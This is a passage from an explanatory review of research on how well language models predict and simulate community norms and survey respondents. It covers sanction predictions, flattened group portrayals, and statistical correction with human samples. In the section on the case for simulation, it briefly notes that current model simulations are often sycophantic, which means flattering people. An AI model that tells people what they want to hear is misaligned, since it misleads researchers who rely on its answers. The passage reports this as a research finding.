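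Rai and colleagues collected 450 everyday violations, such as a man wearing his friend's and his brother's underwear. They asked 871 Americans how family and close friends, acquaintances, and strangers would and should react. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions.

Human participants expected less action from those who were less close to the offender. "Do nothing" made up 22% of the responses for family and close friends, 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers. Verbal or physical confrontation fell from 35% to 12.5% to 8% across the same groups. The models predicted too much punishment, and the three open models overstated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. When the question changed from what people would do to what they should do, the models moved from gossip to verbal confrontation, while the participants preferred restraint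 in both cases. However, the commercial models did shift towards "do nothing" for strangers.

The models' accuracy in predicting whether anyone would impose a sanction was lowest for strangers, with an average F1 score of 0.48. The paper gives two different sets of averages for closer relationships, but in both the score falls as relationships become more distant. Some of that fall occurs because F1 depends on how common sanctions are. A program that always predicted a sanction would score 0.89 if 80% of cases led to one, but 0.57 if 40% did. The models' overprediction of punishment is therefore better evidence of a problem than the falling score.

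The models also predicted less shame and guilt, feelings that restrain people, than participants did. These made up about 19% of the emotions that participants expected observing family and close friends to feel themselves, compared with 4% to 11% in the models' responses.

Rai and colleagues suggest that training text contains more moral outrage than everyday restraint, or that post-training rewards decisive judgments. The first explanation would be another case of reporting bias, but the study tested no base models, so it cannot separate the two. The human answers are also predictions, not observations of what bystanders did, and people tend to overestimate how harshly others will react. If the participants did so, the models are even further from actual behaviour than from the participants' answers.

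### What rules, examples and feedback can do

Despite these failures, models do not seem limited to the norms in their training text. Some of Wynn and colleagues' modules learned from examples to begin their messages with "gramblix", a norm that web text is unlikely to have taught them. The best models in LoSoNA adopted most of the groups' norms after a one-sentence hint. When a model breaks a local norm, the cause may be a missing hint or a strong default style, both of which are easier to fix than a lack of ability.

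Rules alone helped little in the Wikipedia experiment, but a new editor who had read only the policy would struggle too. New editors learn by seeing their changes undone and reading the explanations. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest giving models similar help, either by supplying the article's talk page or by training them further on editors' decisions. Researchers have already trained models on Reddit comments in which moderators explain why they removed a post. *Decoding the Rule Book* points out that only a few communities provide such explanations, and that it is unclear whether a violation in one community is also a violation in another. ValueScope needs no explanations because it learns from votes, but it predicts a community's approval and does not write as a member would.

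The largest gap in this research is that neither Wynn and colleagues nor the two Humalike studies report how well human newcomers do at the same tasks. A person who joined three strangers for an eight-turn chat might also misread the mockery, or need several attempts to notice that everyone uses formal address.

A fair test for Wikipedia would use recent edits that the model could not have seen in training. The model would receive the policy, the talk page and a few hundred earlier decisions with the reasons for them. Several experienced editors and several new ones would judge the same passages without knowing what anyone else had decided. If the model agreed with the experienced editors as often as they agreed with one another, it would have learned to apply the norm, regardless of what it had picked up in pretraining.

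## Using model output as evidence about a community

Model output is only a proxy for community practice, something researchers measure in place of what they want to know. Suppose a model writes fifty stories about weddings in some region, and in nearly all of them the guests give cash in envelopes. Concluding that real wedding guests there give cash depends on five assumptions.

### The chain from text to practice

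1. The practice leaves text. A researcher can test this by asking guests what they gave and comparing their answers with what they post about weddings. The link fails for people who write nothing online. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, point out that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet.
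2. The text is in the training data in fair proportion. If the data are public, the researcher can search them and see whether guests or travel writers wrote the passages about cash. State media's large share of Uyghur web text is one example of a badly skewed source.
3. Training keeps the pattern. The base model's stories should mention cash about as often as comparable human stories in the data do, and post-training should not change this much. It did change the OLMo models' mentions of Japan.
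4. Elicitation recovers it. Stories, news reports and direct answers should agree, in the local language as well as in English. In the World Bank study of gender roles, they did not.
5. The community has not changed since. Only recent evidence from the community can show this. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that one simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. A lack of text about those questions could also explain the misses.

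If each of the five links independently had a 90% chance of holding, all five would hold 59% of the time. In practice, the links probably tend to fail together. When a community writes little online, outsiders write most of the model's training text about it, and few people can notice when the model's stories are wrong.

Failures can also cancel out. If guests rarely write about cash gifts but travel writers mention them constantly, the model might get the frequency right by luck. One correct answer about a wedding custom is therefore weak evidence that the model will be right about the next. A custom's absence is even harder to interpret. If no story mentions cash, it may be that nobody gives it or that one of the first four links has failed.

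### What different uses demand

How much of the inference from model output to a community has to hold depends on how the researcher uses the output. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that researchers should limit their claims from simulations to what their validation can support.

Using model output to suggest hypotheses requires the least accuracy. A researcher who reads the fifty stories and then asks real guests about cash loses only a little time if the model was wrong. The bigger risk is that the stories leave out a custom and the researcher may not think to ask about it.

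Labelling human text takes more work, but the model no longer has to know what guests do. If the researcher collects 10,000 posts by recent wedding guests and has a model mark those that describe a gift of cash, the evidence comes from the community itself. The posts may still be unrepresentative, and the model may misread them. Some passages require local knowledge to understand. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) argue that models can help researchers describe such context on a large scale. They give the example of a thumbs-up, which signals approval in Western cultures but can express contempt in parts of the Middle East and Africa. In the Wikipedia experiment, GPT-4 mistook a reported insult for the writer's own opinion. People can find such errors by checking a sample of the model's labels.

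Replacing human respondents is the most demanding use of model output. The researcher asks the model to answer as particular people would and treats the answers as survey data. Every step linking the community to the model's output has to be reliable, and the model also has to reproduce how much the community's members disagree.

### Tests of simulated respondents

In the usual method, a prompt describes a person by traits such as age, sex and education, and the model answers a survey as that person. Researchers call the result a silicon sample or a synthetic survey.

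*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared individual people with simulated versions of them. The researchers asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic, gave their views again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models then simulated each participant from a prompt that included the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first answer.

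Five of the six models showed no detectable overall lean in their predicted final answers; the exception was Llama 3.3 70B. On a five-point scale, the average error ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama. Most models gave too many neutral answers, and all six changed their answers more often than people did, usually by a small amount. Leaving out the demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference in the three models tested this way.

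All six models failed when they also had to predict the first answers. This is the most important result for the study of norms, because first answers are what a survey would collect. The simulation worked only when the researchers had already collected those answers.

Even the success with real first answers is modest. Many people kept their original view, so a program that copied everyone's first answer would be exactly right for them, and its average error would equal the average size of the participants' changes. A useful simulation has to do better than that. Some errors also cancelled out in the overall result. Gemini's simulated participants lowered their support for a basic income by 0.54 points if the survey had presented it as a good idea, but by only 0.05 if the survey had presented the opposite view. Real participants' support fell by about the same amount either way (0.43 and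 0.36).

The models' rankings of the comments were unrelated to the participants'. However, the participants also disagreed widely about which comments were convincing, so even a very good model might not have scored much higher.

Other tests have compared models with simple baselines. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a table of the most common answers among real people with the same demographic details. On ten questions about American attitudes, the models at best matched the table. On 16 questions about values in 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) used an even simpler baseline, which gave every group the survey's average answer. Across ten surveys from the United States and Canada, three leading models described groups less accurately than this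 baseline. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

The four models that Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well. But *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) notes that such a match does not show that the individual answers or the relationships between groups are right.

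Consistency is not a sign of accuracy either. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research centre's blog, describes a survey about plant-based meat that researchers repeated in three weekly waves, alongside 21 simulated versions. The simulated samples became good at reproducing their own results but not equally good at reproducing people's. Similarly, a researcher who reran the wedding stories and found cash in them again would have learned about the model's habits rather than what guests do.

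### Flattened groups and exaggerated differences

Wang and colleagues studied how models portray groups of Americans. They had four models from 2023 answer questions as members of 16 groups, such as Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. They also collected answers from 3,200 people. Some answered as members of their own group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to.

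For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own words. The effect was most consistent for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The researchers attribute the effect to the fact that people rarely state their identity when they write, so text that names a group often comes from outside it. This would be a failure of the second link in the chain. Replacing the label "Black man" with a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, often brought the answers closer to those of real members, as the explanation would predict.

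The models also flattened the groups, giving less varied answers than real members did. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's word choice more random, made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied as people's.

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to pretraining, which they say rewards more likely text, and they expect flattening to persist in newer models. This explanation is doubtful because pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, including those of minority views. Post-training, which can exaggerate a majority view, is a more likely cause, although the study did not compare base models with their post-trained versions.

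More recent studies seem to disagree about whether models make groups too alike or too different. According to *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), real groups that differ substantially often come out nearly the same in simulations. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found the opposite for American political parties, with party explaining 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones. In one of the most extreme cases that Chen, Zhu and Zheng report, politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Ratto found both distortions, depending on the topic.

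A single habit could produce both. Suppose a model gives every simulated person the majority answer of their group:

| Share of real people who agree | Simulated share | Real gap | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A 55%, group B 45% | 100% and 0% | 10 points | 100 points |
| Group A 70%, group B 55% | 100% and 100% | 15 points | None |

In the first row, if the groups are the same size, membership explains 1% of the variation among real people and all of it in the simulation. In the second row, the simulation erases a larger real difference between the groups. In both rows, it also removes all disagreement within each group. Real models are less extreme, and nobody has shown that this tendency accounts for the published results. But it would fit the finding in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), part of a Pew Research Center study, that simulated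 respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

Failing to reproduce a community's disagreements is a serious error in a study of norms. A custom that 55% of a community follows may be a matter of taste or a norm in dispute. If the custom looks unanimous in the simulation, the researcher will probably report a settled norm.

### The case for simulation

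Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that simulations could help where human data falls short. Surveys are expensive, representative samples are hard to get and some people never reply. Simulations could also explore questions that researchers can't put to real people, such as how a past society would have reacted to a different event. Anthis and colleagues accept that current simulations are often too uniform, biased and sycophantic, but think researchers can solve these problems. They argue that most studies have used only a few of the available ways to improve accuracy. For now, they recommend simulation for pilot studies and exploration, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false one.

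One approach replaces the short demographic description in the prompt with a transcript of a long interview. Researchers simulated 1,052 Americans this way, and the simulations predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. Another approach is to train the model further. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 past experiments and improved their predictions for experiments that were not in the training set. Both methods need plenty of human data first. They may let researchers ask more questions of people they have already studied, but they are less help with a community that nobody has interviewed.

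The defenders' best evidence comes from using models to predict the results of experiments. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments involving 119,330 people. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The same was true for experiments still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory does not explain the accuracy. However, the predicted effects were too large, at around twice the real size according to Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology. He also notes that combining the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone.

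These results are compatible with the failures in surveys, because an experiment measures the difference between two conditions. If a model overestimates support for vaccination by 20 points whichever message people read, the error disappears when the researcher subtracts one result from the other, but it remains when the researcher wants to know how many people support vaccination, or how many wedding guests give cash. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that simulated surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Bickley writes that in the experiments accuracy was somewhat better for white and Republican samples. A model may therefore be accurate about a group in one task and inaccurate about the same group in another.

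Some objections would remain even if the simulations were accurate, because they are about leaving people out. The Pew Research Center says that a core point of polling is to ask real people about their views. Wang and colleagues say that outsiders have a long history of speaking for disabled people and other marginalised groups, and that simulating these groups continues that history.

### Correcting the estimate with a human sample

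A researcher can use a biased model and still get an unbiased estimate by having people check a random sample of its work. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. As *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains, it works with the predictions of any model, and the confidence intervals remain valid. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a general formula, which for a percentage amounts to

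estimate = h + λ(M − m)

Here *h* is the share of the checked sample in which human coders find the practice, *m* is the share of the same sample in which the model finds it, and *M* is the share of the unchecked texts in which the model finds it. λ sets how much weight the model gets. The sample is random, so *M* and *m* are equal on average however biased the model is, and the second term adds no bias. It corrects for a sample that happens to contain unusually many or few examples of the practice.

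In an invented case, a model labels 10,000 posts by wedding guests and finds gifts of cash in 70% of them. Treated as ordinary data, this gives a margin of error of only 0.9 points. Human coders then read a random 200 of the posts:

| | Coders find the practice | Coders do not |
|---|---|---|
| Model finds the practice | 102 | 34 |
| Model does not | 6 | 58 |

The model finds the practice in 68% of this sample and the coders find it in 54%, so the model's figure is 14 points too high. With λ = 1, the estimate is 54 + (70 − 68) = 56%. The margin of error (for a 95% interval) is

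1.96 × √[(40/200 − 0.14²)/200 + 0.7 × 0.3/9,800] = 0.06

or 6 points. The first term comes from the 40 disagreements in the sample, and the second, which is tiny, from the unchecked posts. The 200 human labels alone would have given 54%, plus or minus 7 points.

The correction removes the bias, but the 9,800 unchecked posts add only about as much precision as coding another 70 by hand. The gain is small because the model and the coders disagreed too often. If they had disagreed on only 10 posts, five in each direction, the margin would have been about 3 points. Consistent errors are also easier to correct than unpredictable ones, since subtraction removes a constant error. Choosing λ to minimise the margin helps slightly. The best value here is about 0.64, which gives an estimate of 55%, plus or minus 5.5 points. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), using the model's probabilities instead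 of its yes-or-no labels can also improve precision.

The same method works for simulated respondents. The researcher surveys a random sample of the community, has the model predict the answers of both the sample and everyone else, and corrects the predictions. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when combining human answers with predictions improves precision in experiments and how to divide a budget between the two. If the predictions hardly track individual answers, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng found, the best λ will be close to zero and the model will add almost nothing. Researchers also cannot make the correction for communities they cannot reach, where a simulated survey is most tempting.

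Even a perfect correction only improves the estimate of what the coders would find in the posts. It cannot show whether guests who post about weddings give cash as often as guests who don't post about them.

### When people take up a model's norms

Models can change the norms that researchers use them to study, because members of the community use models too. A guest may ask an assistant how much to give, and a couple may have one write the note about presents on their invitation. If enough people follow the same advice, it can become the custom. Suppose 40% of guests give cash, but the estimate from a model's stories is 60%. If the model's advice raises the real figure to 50%, its error falls from 20 percentage points to 10, although the model has not changed. A researcher who tested the model only afterwards would overestimate how accurately it had described the community before people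 took its advice.

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, simulated what might happen if a whole population adopted a model's judgments. They gave 21 models short accounts in which one person helps another or refuses, and asked whether the first person deserves a good or bad reputation. Almost all the models approved of helping people with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing them. The models differed over people with a bad reputation. Many approved of helping them but disagreed about whether refusing was acceptable. Llama 3.3 70B mostly approved of refusing and disapproved of helping.

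The researchers then ran a simulation of 100 agents who could see each other's reputations and tended to copy whichever strategy paid best. Cooperation depended heavily on the rule for judging people who deal with someone of bad reputation:

| Rule | Helping someone with a bad reputation | Refusing to help them | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | 75% |
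| Image Score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Llama 3.3 70B came closest to Stern Judging and produced the most cooperation. But when agents held private opinions of one another instead of sharing public reputations, cooperation under Llama's norm fell almost to zero. A small difference between two models' judgments could therefore matter a great deal if people relied on those judgments.

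The simulation assumes that everyone adopts the model's judgments, so it is not evidence that people do. Pires and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models can influence people's political opinions, moral judgments and social norms. But a community's norm changes in Bicchieri's sense only if enough members also come to expect the new behaviour of one another. To detect this, researchers would need to ask people about those expectations before and after an assistant becomes popular, preferably in places where people took it up at different times.

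Model output can also feed back into the human data that researchers use as a check. Model-written text is already mixed into Wikipedia and the wider web, and Pohl and colleagues warn of "LLM pollution", in which answers that researchers take for human come partly or wholly from a model. In the wedding example, if the coders had let the same model label their 200 posts without saying so, the two sets of labels would have agreed perfectly, and the "corrected" estimate would have been 70%, with a margin of error of less than one point.
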